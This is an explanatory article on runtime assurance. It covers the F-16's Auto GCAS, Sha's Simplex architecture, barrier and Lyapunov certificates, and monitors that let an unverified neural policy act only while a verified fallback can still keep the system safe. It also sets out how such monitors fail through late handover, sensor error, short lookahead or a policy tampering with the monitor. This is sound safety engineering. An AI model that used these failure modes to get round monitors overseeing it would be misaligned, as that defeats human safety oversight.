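# Handing control between AI policies according to which is certified for the current situation

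## Letting an unverified policy act under a verified one

Runtime assurance keeps a system safe by checking it while it runs and overriding it when necessary, rather than relying only on verification beforehand. It lets a capable but unverified policy (a rule for choosing actions, without a proof that the rule is safe) run a machine as long as a simpler, verified policy could still take over and keep the machine out of danger. The F-16 fighter has carried such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), for more than a decade. On 5 May 2016, it took control of an F-16 over Arizona whose pilot had passed out and pulled the aircraft out of a dive.

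*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened after a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out the altitude and then told him to pull up, while his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "recover" three times. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student woke to the instructor's voice and began to pull up too, but the system had already started the recovery.

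Auto GCAS continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile that it builds from elevation data stored on board. As soon as the predicted path touches the profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground, then returns control to the pilot. Air Combat Command reports that before the Air Force adopted the system, its testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. Thuloweit dates the first operational installations to 2013, but Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the start of the F-16 retrofit to September 2014, which agrees with the date Hobbs and colleagues give.

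The latest official count of lives saved, from November 2022, is 15. *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) attributes it to the Air Force Safety Center's chief of aviation safety, and lists 11 F-16s and three F-22s saved. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) cites an Air Force figure from the same year of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch spoke of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The counts differ partly because Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, regards only one of the three F-22 incidents as a definite save, while the Safety Center includes all three. Any such figure depends on a judgement about what the pilot would have done without help, though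 the May 2016 case leaves little room for doubt.

That case also shows why the system has to act rather than only warn. The cockpit voice and the instructor both gave timely warnings, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. The US Navy's Super Hornets still had a warning-only system in late 2025, when the service began looking for software to automate the recovery. Pilots did not welcome the idea at first. An Air Force safety engineer who spent 18 years working with them told Cremedas that their early attitude was "I don't like the computer flying my airplane", but that they had since come to accept it. The design partly addresses this complaint, because the autopilot waits until the last moment and the pilot can override it.

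### Policy, state, action and monitor

A policy is a rule, learned or hand-written, that picks an action from what the system observes. Control engineers call it a controller. The state is the set of quantities that describe the system at one moment, such as an aircraft's position, speed and attitude. An action is a command that the system can carry out, such as moving the aircraft's control surfaces. The monitor checks the state and the proposed action and decides which policy acts.

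In the F-16, the pilot acts as the unverified policy. The roll and the 5 g pull are the fallback policy, which takes over when the unverified one may no longer act. Hobbs and colleagues write the monitor and the fallback as one function. It takes the state *x* and the desired action *u*, and returns an actual action *u*′ that keeps the system safe and is otherwise as close to *u* as possible, usually *u* itself.

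That function doesn't depend on what produced *u*, so the same monitor can supervise a human pilot, a hand-tuned autopilot or a neural network, and engineers can retrain the network without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to raise confidence in a system, but they still expect its builders to have some grounds for trusting the unverified policy. The proof also applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and it no longer holds where the real machine differs enough from that model.

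### Why not verify the capable policy itself

Verifying a policy means showing that it meets its requirements in every state it may encounter. Testing alone can rarely show this. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it occurs about once in a billion flight hours, and 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to log a billion hours.

A policy that is a large neural network is hard to verify for a different reason. The network turns observations into actions through thousands or billions of learned numbers, and no engineer chose any of them for a reason that a proof could use. In one common design, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the network follows a different linear formula for each pattern. A small network of 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, roughly 10⁹⁰. Most of them never occur, but a proof has to cover every one that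 can. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have verified some neural controllers, but judge that the complexity of these systems often rules out a rigorous guarantee.

A simple policy is far more tractable. Take the pull-up itself, for an idealised aircraft that holds a constant speed *V*. If it pulls *n* g out of a dive at an angle γ below the horizon, then before it is level it loses a height of

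(*V*²/*g*) · ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)],

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. At 400 knots and 5 g this comes to about 1,000 feet from a 45-degree dive and about 3,200 feet from a vertical one, plus whatever the aircraft drops while it rolls upright. A real F-16 needs a richer model than this. Even so, the outcome depends on a handful of quantities, and engineers can work through the whole range of each.

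The fallback policy can be simple because it only has to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, not win a dogfight or save fuel. Runtime assurance therefore requires a proof only for this part of the system.

### Sha's sorting example

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha explains the principle with a program that has to sort a list. Correctness is critical, while speed is only desirable. The programmer has two routines. Bubble Sort is slow but short enough to be formally proven correct. The other, which Sha calls ComplexFastSort, is fast, but nobody has managed to verify it.

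Bubble Sort may need about half a trillion comparisons to sort a list of a million items, while a good fast method needs about 20 million. Teaching slides from the University of Illinois present the choice between them as an exam question. A student remembers Bubble Sort well but has a 50 per cent chance of getting the faster quicksort right. A fast and correct program earns an A, a slow and correct one earns a B, and an incorrect one fails.

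Sha's answer is to use both routines, in this order:

1. ComplexFastSort runs first, in its own virtual machine, so that a crash or a stray write to memory cannot damage anything else.
2. It can touch the list only through a small verified component, which lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them.
3. A timer limits how long it may take, based on the speed its makers promised.
4. If it finishes in time, the verified component goes through the result once and checks that each item is in order with the next.
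5. If the result passes, the system releases it. If the result fails, or the timer runs out, Bubble Sort does the job.

Step 2 is easy to overlook, but a check for order alone would accept an empty list or a list of a million zeros. Because the fast routine can only rearrange items, its output must contain the same items as its input, so only their order needs checking. That check takes little compute, just under a million comparisons for a million items.

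The system is then correct whatever ComplexFastSort does, because every released list has either passed the check or come from the verified routine. The time is also bounded, since in the worst case the user waits for the time limit, the check and then Bubble Sort. The argument doesn't depend on how the fast routine works, so Sha points out that a person sorting by hand could take its place. He sees the same need in hospitals, where patients recovering from surgery press a button to give themselves morphine. The pump as a whole has to be safe even though nobody can verify the patient.

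### What changes when the output is an action

Sorting suits this arrangement unusually well because an answer is much easier to check than to find, and a wrong answer does no harm while it is still in memory. Control of a physical system generally has neither advantage.

A command to move an elevator by two degrees can't be checked the way a list can be checked for order, and Sha observes that there is often no way to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct. The command also can't be taken back, because once the aircraft has pitched down, it is lower and faster than before. Bubble Sort can start again from the original list, but a fallback policy has to start from wherever the unverified policy left the aircraft. If it takes over in a steep dive 200 feet above a ridge, the aircraft will hit the ridge even if the pull-up is perfectly verified.

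So the check has to come before the action. Sha proposes checking the state the command would lead to, rather than whether the command is a good one. If the command might take the system out of the region where the simple controller can still stabilise it, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise the command goes through with "the benefit of doubt". (The section on the Simplex architecture below covers the exact switching rule and the proof that it works.) A clumsy or wasteful command can pass this test if the simple controller could still stabilise the system afterwards, so the guarantee covers safety but not how well the machine does its job.

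This makes safety depend more on prediction. The sorting check only has to inspect a finished list, while a monitor over a physical system needs a model of how the system moves, an accurate reading of its present state, and enough time to act on the result. Auto GCAS depends on satellite positioning and a digital map of the terrain, according to AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop it. An error in either could make the recovery start too late, even if the pull-up itself is sound.

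### From factory upgrades to the Boeing 777

The idea grew out of the more mundane problem of changing a plant's software without stopping the plant. Sha and his colleagues worked on it in the early 1990s, with papers on airborne radar in 1992 and on software failures in control systems in 1993, and called their design Simplex. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve yield and quality with a small software change. But the technician who wrote the old code had left, the last attempt to modify it had brought down the whole process, and the line manager refused to allow another.

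Engineers usually protected against computer failure by running copies of one program on several computers and taking the majority's output. This guards against a broken computer but not against a mistake that all the copies share, so it was of no use here. It also makes the program nearly impossible to improve. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, the new version's output wins even when a bug has made it wrong.

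Sha and colleagues argued that the programs need not agree. Two controllers may give different outputs as long as both meet the stated requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep a passenger breathing. They separated safety requirements, which exclude states that involve damage or injury, from performance requirements such as response time. A trusted safety unit could then keep the plant within safe limits while a new and possibly faulty controller was used to improve performance. They demonstrated this by balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless its base keeps moving, and inviting spectators to rewrite the control software and add any bugs they liked. The spectators could improve the balancing but not make it worse. A pendulum is a small system with well-understood physics, so the demonstration is stronger evidence that the logic is sound than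 that it scales.

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha turned the upgrade technique into a general principle for dependable software. He questioned the common belief that diversity among programs makes a system robust, and proposed relying on simplicity instead. In a thesis supervised by Sha, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), Crenshaw describes the result as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. She applied it to a laboratory fleet of small cars that had been colliding because the vision system got their positions wrong. In her version, the vision system also outputs a confidence estimate for each position, and a car stops when its position is too uncertain.

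Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its flight computers hold two sets of control laws, the formulas that turn the pilot's inputs and the sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. The normal set, which Boeing wrote for the 777, is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary set derives from the laws of the older Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha writes that the aircraft, when flying under the normal laws, should stay within the envelope in which the secondary laws can keep it stable.

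The 747 control laws serve as the fallback because of their long record in service, and Sha cites no formal proof of them. He counts them as simple because they are mature and well understood. That is weaker support than Bubble Sort has, but it is common in engineering, where "verified" can mean anything from a machine-checked theorem to decades of flying without incident. The assurance of the whole system is no stronger than the evidence for its fallback.

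Later designs apply the principle in three main ways. A Simplex architecture hands full control to a fallback policy when the unverified policy is about to leave the region where the fallback can still keep the system safe. Shields and safety filters leave the unverified policy in control and block or adjust only the actions that would be unsafe. When no single fallback suits every situation, a system can carry several policies, each with a certificate (a checkable demonstration of where that policy is safe), and choose one whose certificate covers the current state.

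## What it means for a policy to be certified for a situation

A policy is certified for a situation when someone has shown that it meets a stated requirement from any state in a given region, and the system's current state is in that region. The certification applies to one policy, one requirement, one region and one model of how the system moves, and it no longer holds if any of these changes. The F-16's pull-up can't save an aircraft that is already too low, so calling a fallback policy "verified" means little unless its designers also specify the states from which it works.

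### A car driving at a wall

Hobbs and colleagues explain the basic sets with the example of a car that drives straight at a wall. Let *x* be the car's position in metres, with the wall at 0 and negative numbers in front of it, and let *v* be its speed towards the wall in metres per second. The policy chooses the acceleration *u*, from −1 (full braking) to +1. The only safety rule is that *x* must never exceed 0.

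The constraint set consists of all states that break no safety rule at this moment. Here that means every state with *x* ≤ 0, whatever the speed. A car two feet from the wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour is still in the constraint set, although no action can prevent the crash.

The safe set leaves such states out. It is the part of the constraint set from which a given policy can keep the system inside the constraint set for ever. Under full braking the car needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop, and it has a distance of −*x* available. It can stop in time if −*x* is at least *v*²/2, or in other words if

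*h* = −2*x* − *v*² ≥ 0.

(This applies while the car moves towards the wall. A car that stands still or rolls away is safe anywhere in front of it.)

Suppose the car is 8 metres from the wall, so *x* = −8. At a speed of 3, *h* is 16 − 9 = 7, and full braking stops the car 3.5 metres short. At a speed of 5, *h* is 16 − 25 = −9, and even if the car brakes fully at once, it hits the wall two seconds later at a speed of 3. The highest safe speed at this distance is 4. A monitor that measured only distance would not detect the problem until the car reached the wall.

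A set is forward invariant under a policy if the system, once inside, never leaves. The safe set has this property under full braking because *h* changes at a rate of −2*v*(1 + *u*), which is zero when *u* = −1. A car that begins full braking at *h* = 7 still has *h* = 7 when it comes to rest. By Nagumo's theorem, a policy keeps a reasonably smooth system inside the set exactly when *h* is not falling at any state where *h* = 0, so it is enough to check the edge. For the car, every acceleration above −1 makes *h* fall, so full braking is the only choice at the edge. Further inside, the policy can choose any acceleration for the moment.

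The function *h* is a certificate, a checkable object showing that a policy meets a requirement when it starts from any state in a stated set. The certificate supports a claim about all future time, but checking the claim doesn't require following the car through that time.

Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the policy. A gentler driver who never brakes harder than −½ needs a distance of *v*² to stop. At a speed of 3, that is 9 metres, so a car 8 metres from the wall hits it, although full braking would have stopped it in time. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any policy could achieve, and for this car full braking achieves it. In real systems, usually nobody knows the viability kernel, and the certified region (the states for which a policy has a valid certificate) covers only part of it, either because the policy is weaker than the best one or because the certificate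 doesn't cover every state the policy keeps safe.

### What different certificates prove

The car's *h* is a barrier function, which proves that a system stays out of the states it must avoid. In the usual form, *h* can fall no faster than in proportion to its own value, so it falls more slowly as it nears zero and never crosses it. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) treats barrier functions as one of three common kinds of certificate, along with Lyapunov functions and contraction metrics, which prove that a system can follow a moving target. A barrier function does not prove that a system will reach a destination, since a car that never leaves its parking space also satisfies it.

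A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a goal. It works like a measure of energy that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else and always decreasing along the way. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up at the goal, and a Lyapunov function certifies some part of that region.

One of the examples that Hobbs and colleagues give behaves like a weight on a damped spring, with position *x*, speed *v* and acceleration −*x* − *v*. The rule is that position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. Take

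*V* = 1.2*x*² + 0.2*xv* + 1.1*v*².

The rate of change of *V* over time is −0.2*x*² − 2*v*², which is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre. The states with *V* ≤ 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square and fills about 69 per cent of it. From any state in the ellipse, the weight stays in the ellipse and comes to rest. This *V* therefore also serves as a barrier function, as every Lyapunov function can. Some states in the corners of the square are safe too, but we can't identify them with this *V*.

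Many tasks need both guarantees at once. For example, a docking spacecraft must reach the other craft without approaching too fast. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a reach-while-avoid certificate for such tasks. The certificate is a function *V* over the states that satisfies three conditions, which use two thresholds, α and a lower one β, and a small positive number ε.

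1. *V* is at most β at every starting state.
2. From every state outside the goal where *V* is at most β, one time step under the policy lowers *V* by at least ε.
3. *V* is at least α at every unsafe state.

*V* starts at or below β and can only fall until the spacecraft reaches the goal, so it never rises to α, where the unsafe states are. If *V* has a lowest possible value, it can't keep falling for ever, so the spacecraft must reach the goal in a finite number of steps. The certificate hardly limits that number, though. Mandal and colleagues set ε to one ten-millionth, so a drop of one unit in *V* might take ten million steps. In simulation, most of the networks they tried docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

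Checking such conditions is hard, and finding a function that meets them is harder. Lyapunov's theory is more than a century old, but Dawson and colleagues date general numerical methods for building certificates to roughly the last decade. Before that, engineers designed a function by hand for each system, which took intuition and some luck. If polynomials describe the system's motion, a technique called sum-of-squares optimisation can search for a certificate automatically, but it scales poorly with the number of state variables.

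The newer approach trains a neural network to be the certificate, often together with the policy. The trained network may still violate a condition in some states, so a separate program has to check it. Mandal and colleagues train the policy and the certificate until neither makes an error on the training data, then use a verifier called Marabou to search for any state that violates a condition. If it finds one, they add nearby states to the training data and repeat the process. They stop when Marabou proves that no violation exists, or after 12 hours.

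It often ended after 12 hours. They tried starting areas from 2 to 10 metres across, five times each, and the standard method produced a verified certificate in only one of the 25 attempts, for the smallest area. They then fixed the value of *V* by hand in the goal and in the unsafe states, so that the network had to learn only the rest. This worked for areas up to 6 metres across, but not for 8 or 10. Larger areas required linking several policies and certificates in a chain, as a later section explains.

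### How large a policy anyone can certify

The policy in that experiment has two layers of 20 artificial neurons, or about 560 learned numbers, and the spacecraft has four state variables (two for position and two for velocity). The certificate is a larger network, with layers of 30 neurons. Mandal and colleagues looked for the smallest networks that would let the loop finish in reasonable time.

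In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) worked at a similar scale, formally verifying policies for three simulated systems. The last column below compares the volume of the largest region they certified with that of the box of states they examined.

| System | State dimensions | Policy network | Share of the box certified |
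|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 4 layers, 8 neurons wide | about 16% |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | 4 layers, 8 neurons wide | about 66% |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 2 layers, 8 neurons wide | about 4% |

There may be no policy that could reach the goal from some of the uncertified states, so the low percentages may not be due entirely to the method. Long and colleagues got these regions by relaxing the Lyapunov condition so that *V* may rise for a step as long as its weighted average over the next few steps falls. For the pendulum, this more than doubled the certified region. It also weakened the guarantee. The system still ends up at the goal, but the region is no longer forward invariant, so the system may leave it for a step or two on the way. A monitor that relied on the system staying inside would need a further check.

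Neither group has worked with a system nearly as large as the robots most people have in mind. Long and colleagues list humanoids and dexterous robot hands as untried, and say that formally verifying learned policies together with their certificates remains computationally challenging. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (November 2025), Xu, Serry and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about a different family of methods, which calculate all the states that a system under a neural policy could reach. Those methods still scale poorly to systems with many state variables and to long periods.

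Networks this small might still be enough for a fallback policy, since its job is narrow.

### Computing the region beforehand or simulating the fallback

For the car, a monitor only has to compute *h* from *x* and *v* and check whether it is positive. Hobbs and colleagues call a set defined by such a formula an explicit safe set. Engineers do the hard work of finding the formula before the system runs, and the check takes almost no time. But for a complicated machine, finding the formula may be intractable, and the methods that succeed tend to give a region much smaller than the true safe region.

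The alternative is to test one state at a time, without describing the whole region. The monitor simulates what would happen if the fallback policy took over now, and accepts the present state if the simulated path breaks no safety rule and ends in a state already known to be safe for ever. Hobbs and colleagues call the collection of such end states a backup set. For a car, the set can be any state in which the car has stopped in front of the wall. An aeroplane can't stand still, so its backup set might be a circle it can fly indefinitely. For a spacecraft near another one, the set can be a particular family of ellipses around the other craft, along which the spacecraft drifts with its thrusters off. Small backup sets are much easier to find than large ones, and the simulation lets the monitor also accept any state from which the fallback can safely reach them.

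A monitor can simulate a few seconds ahead even for a machine with many state variables. If an obstacle appears, the monitor can add it to the simulation, whereas a precomputed safe region may be unusable until engineers recalculate it. Auto GCAS also uses a predicted path and an onboard terrain map rather than a stored list of safe states.

The drawback is that safety now depends on a forecast made in real time. Small errors in the model or the sensor readings grow along the simulated path, so long recoveries are harder to trust than short ones. Designers can shorten the path by finding a larger backup set, but that brings back some of the work they wanted to avoid. The computer also checks the path only at separate moments, so the system could in principle break a rule between checks. Hobbs and colleagues consider the approximation good enough for most purposes, but it is not strictly a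 proof unless the designer adds a margin that covers the gaps.

### Proof, probability, test results and confidence

People call a policy "certified" or "guaranteed safe" on the strength of four quite different kinds of evidence.

A proof over a model covers every state in the certified region, including untested ones, and every later moment, but it is only as reliable as the model. If the car's brakes deliver somewhere between 0.8 and 1, a careful engineer does the proof for 0.8, which lowers the highest safe speed at 8 metres from 4 to about 3.6. A set of states is robustly invariant if the system stays inside it under every disturbance within stated limits. If rain cuts the braking to 0.5, below those limits, the proof still holds for the model, but a car travelling at 3 from 8 metres away hits the wall.

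A probabilistic certificate is also a proof over a model, but it proves an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Engineers need it when a disturbance, such as wind, has no useful upper limit. One common form is a function *B* that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most *B*'s starting value. If *B* starts at 0.01, the chance can't exceed 1 in 100, because a higher chance of ending up where *B* is at least 1 would push the average above 0.01. The proof depends on the model of the wind as well as the model of the machine.

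A statistical bound uses trials to put a limit on how often a policy fails on average, under conditions like those of the trials. It needs no certificate function and, if the trials take place on the real machine, no model. Xu and colleagues use both a proof and a statistical bound. They first compute a series of sets around a planned path for a simple model of a car, and prove that from every state in one set, some permitted steering command leads to the next set, whatever the disturbance. This establishes that a good command exists, but not that their neural network will choose it. They train the network to aim for the middle of the next set, then estimate how well it does with conformal prediction, a method that turns test results into a bound with a stated confidence.

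The fourth kind of evidence is the policy's own confidence, a number it reports about its output. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *GURU* why this can't replace an independent check. A model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never encountered, and its confidence has the same blind spots as its decisions. They work for a company whose product puts an independent check around learned models, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning holds regardless of who makes it. Confidence is still useful as a warning. Crenshaw's laboratory cars stopped when the vision system reported an uncertain position. The safety came from stopping, though, and a confident error would have gone unnoticed.

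Testing a condition at sampled states doesn't prove that it holds everywhere. Besides their small verified policies, Long and colleagues trained candidate Lyapunov functions for several policies from standard reinforcement-learning methods, which learn by trial and error. They tested the Lyapunov condition at 10,000 random states of a pendulum and at a million states of a cart that has to swing a pole upright. It held at every one, and they describe the policies as certified. The state of the cart and pole has four dimensions, though, and a grid of a million points in four dimensions has only about 32 points along each side. The results are good evidence that violations are rare, but the Lyapunov theorem requires that there be none, and the tests don't prove that.

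### A policy that has never failed

Before settling on a small network for their spacecraft, Mandal and colleagues trained networks of several sizes and flew each one 4,000 times in simulation. A network with two layers of 64 neurons docked and kept to the speed limit in 100 per cent of its trials, but it has no certificate for docking.

The policy's certified region is empty, meaning it is not certified for any situation. It has only a statistical bound. If its rounded success rate of 100 per cent means no failures, its failure rate is below roughly 1 in 1,300, with 95 per cent confidence. That is respectable, but far from commercial aviation's one in a billion flight hours.

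The bound also applies only to flights like those in the trials. All 4,000 trials began with the spacecraft at rest, at most 10 metres away in each direction, but a fallback policy usually takes over during another policy's manoeuvre, when the craft is already moving. The results for the other networks are also a reason for caution, because an engineer could not have judged from a network's size whether it was safe. The network with layers of 32 also docked every time, but it kept to the speed limit in only 5 per cent of its trials, while one with layers of 200 did so in 92 per cent.

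A policy without a certificate may still be safe from every state, and someone may eventually prove it. Until then, it can serve as the unverified policy, where its good record is useful but the safety argument doesn't depend on it. It can't serve as the fallback, because the whole argument would then rest on trials that didn't start from the states where the fallback would take over.

### Certificates and certification

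A mathematical certificate is very different from the certificate that an aviation authority issues. Hobbs and colleagues define certification as checking a system against the criteria or standards that apply to all systems of its kind. A regulator looks at requirements, testing, hardware, maintenance and the people who operate the system, and may approve a system that has no mathematical certificate, such as the Boeing 747's control laws. A barrier function could be part of the evidence for certification, but it would not be enough alone.

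Aviation has the most developed rules on this subject, but its authorities broadly agree that the older rules don't fit learned systems. Traditional software assurance traces each requirement down to the lines of code that carry it out, and a neural network has no such lines. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, assuring the safety of learned systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

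ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, published in 2021) is an active standard for runtime assurance. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that are too complex to certify in the usual way. The standard describes a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function around the unassured function, and these parts must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. Manufacturers may then improve the unassured function after the first approval with little further change to that approval. ASTM wrote the practice with drones in mind, but says that it may also suit crewed aircraft. Its worked examples include a ground collision avoidance system and an autopilot based on machine learning.

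The standard for the learned component is not finished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce it as ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. By October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, the method behind many learned control policies, has a target of June 2027.

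The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved from guidance towards rules. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a March 2024 concept paper on AI systems that assist people or work with them, and a formal proposal of 10 November 2025 for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to each field of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). In June 2026 it released a new draft of its concept paper, the first to cover reinforcement learning and operations where no person may be present (EASA, 2026), with comments open until 12 August.

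In 2024 the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety built on seven guiding principles, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluates the available ways to verify such systems. Another American report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, sets out an assurance argument for a network that lines an aircraft up with the runway, at aviation's most demanding assurance level. The argument so far covers only networks that learn from labelled examples, not policies that learn by trial and error.

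Learned control policies are therefore the last part of the subject that aviation guidance has addressed. A manufacturer that wants to fly one can currently use a finished standard for the monitor and fallback around it, but the guidance for the policy itself is still in draft.

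## The Simplex architecture: one learned policy with a verified fallback

In a Simplex architecture, the monitor lets an unverified policy's action through only if the system would still be in the fallback policy's certified region afterwards. Although the monitor checks only one step ahead, this rule can keep a system safe indefinitely.

The unverified policy is now often a neural network, while the fallback is usually much simpler. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the fallback typically stops the machine or performs some other safe operation using classical control methods.

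### The switching rule and its proof

Let *R* be the fallback's certified region. It must contain no unsafe state and be forward invariant under the fallback. At each decision, the monitor does the following:

1. It reads the current state and the action that the unverified policy proposes.
2. It predicts the state that this action would lead to by the next decision.
3. If the predicted state is in *R*, it lets the action through. Otherwise, the fallback chooses the action.

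Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, prove by induction that this rule is safe. When the system is in *R*, the monitor allows a proposed action only after checking that the next state is also in *R*. Otherwise the fallback acts, and it always keeps the system in *R*. A system that starts in *R* therefore stays there, and it never reaches an unsafe state because *R* contains none.

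The proof assumes nothing about the unverified policy, which could be brilliant, random or malicious. It does assume several other things:

1. The system starts in the certified region.
2. The fallback policy keeps the system in that region.
3. The monitor reads the current state correctly and predicts the next one correctly.
4. The handover comes in time.
5. The unverified policy can't tamper with the monitor or the fallback.
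6. The written safety constraint captures the harm that people want to prevent.

Miller and colleagues state only the first two premises as conditions. Their mathematical model assumes the other four: the monitor knows the state exactly, switching takes no time, nothing can interfere with the monitor, and the set of unsafe states is given. Engineers have to establish all six for a real machine. Sha's sorting program, for example, satisfies premise 5 by running the fast routine in its own virtual machine. No proof can establish premise 6, because it concerns whether people wrote down the right rule. If the rule is only that a car must not hit a wall, the monitor will brake just as hard when a lorry is close behind.

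### The car and the wall, one decision at a time

For the car driving at a wall, the certified region of full braking is the set of states where *h* = −2*x* − *v*² is at least 0. Suppose the monitor decides every 0.5 seconds, the car holds each acceleration until the next decision, and the unverified policy always proposes full acceleration.

| Time | State | Predicted state under full acceleration | Decision |
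|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | *x* = −8, *v* = 3, *h* = 7 | *x* = −6.375, *v* = 3.5, *h* = 0.5 | Allow |
| 0.5 s | *x* = −6.375, *v* = 3.5, *h* = 0.5 | *x* = −4.5, *v* = 4, *h* = −7 | Refuse and brake |
| 1 s | *x* = −4.75, *v* = 3, *h* = 0.5 | *x* = −3.125, *v* = 3.5, *h* = −6 | Refuse and brake |

Full braking leaves *h* at 0.5, and the car stops 0.25 metres short of the wall. At 0.5 seconds, the monitor would also have accepted any braking harder than about 0.85 from the unverified policy, since *h* would still have been positive half a second later. *h* never rises while this car moves forwards, so the monitor only needs to check its value at the end of each step, when it is lowest. Other systems may need a separate check for safety during the step.

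A more obvious rule would be to allow any action that doesn't make the car hit the wall by the next decision. Under that rule, the car accelerates at every step, and its predicted positions are −6.375, −4.5, −2.375 and 0. The monitor triggers the brakes only after two seconds, when the car is touching the wall at 5 metres per second.

Looking further ahead only raises the speed above which the monitor fails. From the edge of the certified region, a car at speed *v* under full acceleration reaches the wall in about 0.41*v* seconds, so a monitor that looks two seconds ahead would detect the danger too late at speeds above about 4.8. Miller and colleagues make the same point with a three-state system in which one harmless-looking step makes a violation inevitable. They add that this kind of lookahead is popular in practice, including in air collision avoidance.

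The car also shows how little it takes to break a premise. If the refusal at 0.5 seconds takes effect half a second late, the car is already at *x* = −4.5 with a speed of 4, and full braking only reduces the speed of the crash to about 2.6. If the speedometer reads 3 at the start when the true speed is 3.5, the monitor allows the first acceleration and the car can no longer stop in time. (A later section deals with sensor error.)

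### Switching conditions from barrier certificates

One formula predicts the car's next state, but for a more complicated system, calculating every state an action might lead to can take too long to repeat at each decision. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues avoid most of this work by predicting the value of the barrier function rather than the state.

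At the car's first decision, its speed is 3, and full acceleration would make *h* fall at 12 per second. If that rate stayed constant for half a second, *h* would drop from 7 to 1. The car speeds up during that time, so the real drop is larger, but by at most 0.5. That leaves *h* at 0.5 or more, so the monitor can allow the action. In general, Damare and colleagues approximate the future value of *h* with a Taylor series (a sum built from the function's rates of change), subtract the largest possible error, and switch to the fallback if the result is zero or less. Their error limit applies only while each state variable stays within a stated range, so the monitor also switches if any variable might leave its range during the next step.

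They tested the method in a detailed simulation of a microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The voltage from the solar panels' inverter had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts. The unverified policy was a neural network with four layers of 128 neurons, and the fallback was a droop controller, a standard proportional controller in power engineering. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor used a barrier function with 92 terms to select between the two.

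The researchers tested whether the monitor switched too early by replacing the neural network with a dummy policy that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after 127.4 steps on average, only about nine milliseconds before the voltage would have exceeded the limit at 130.2 steps. In 100 ordinary runs, the neural network never triggered the monitor, and it brought the voltage to its target in 84 milliseconds on average, compared with 116 for the fallback.

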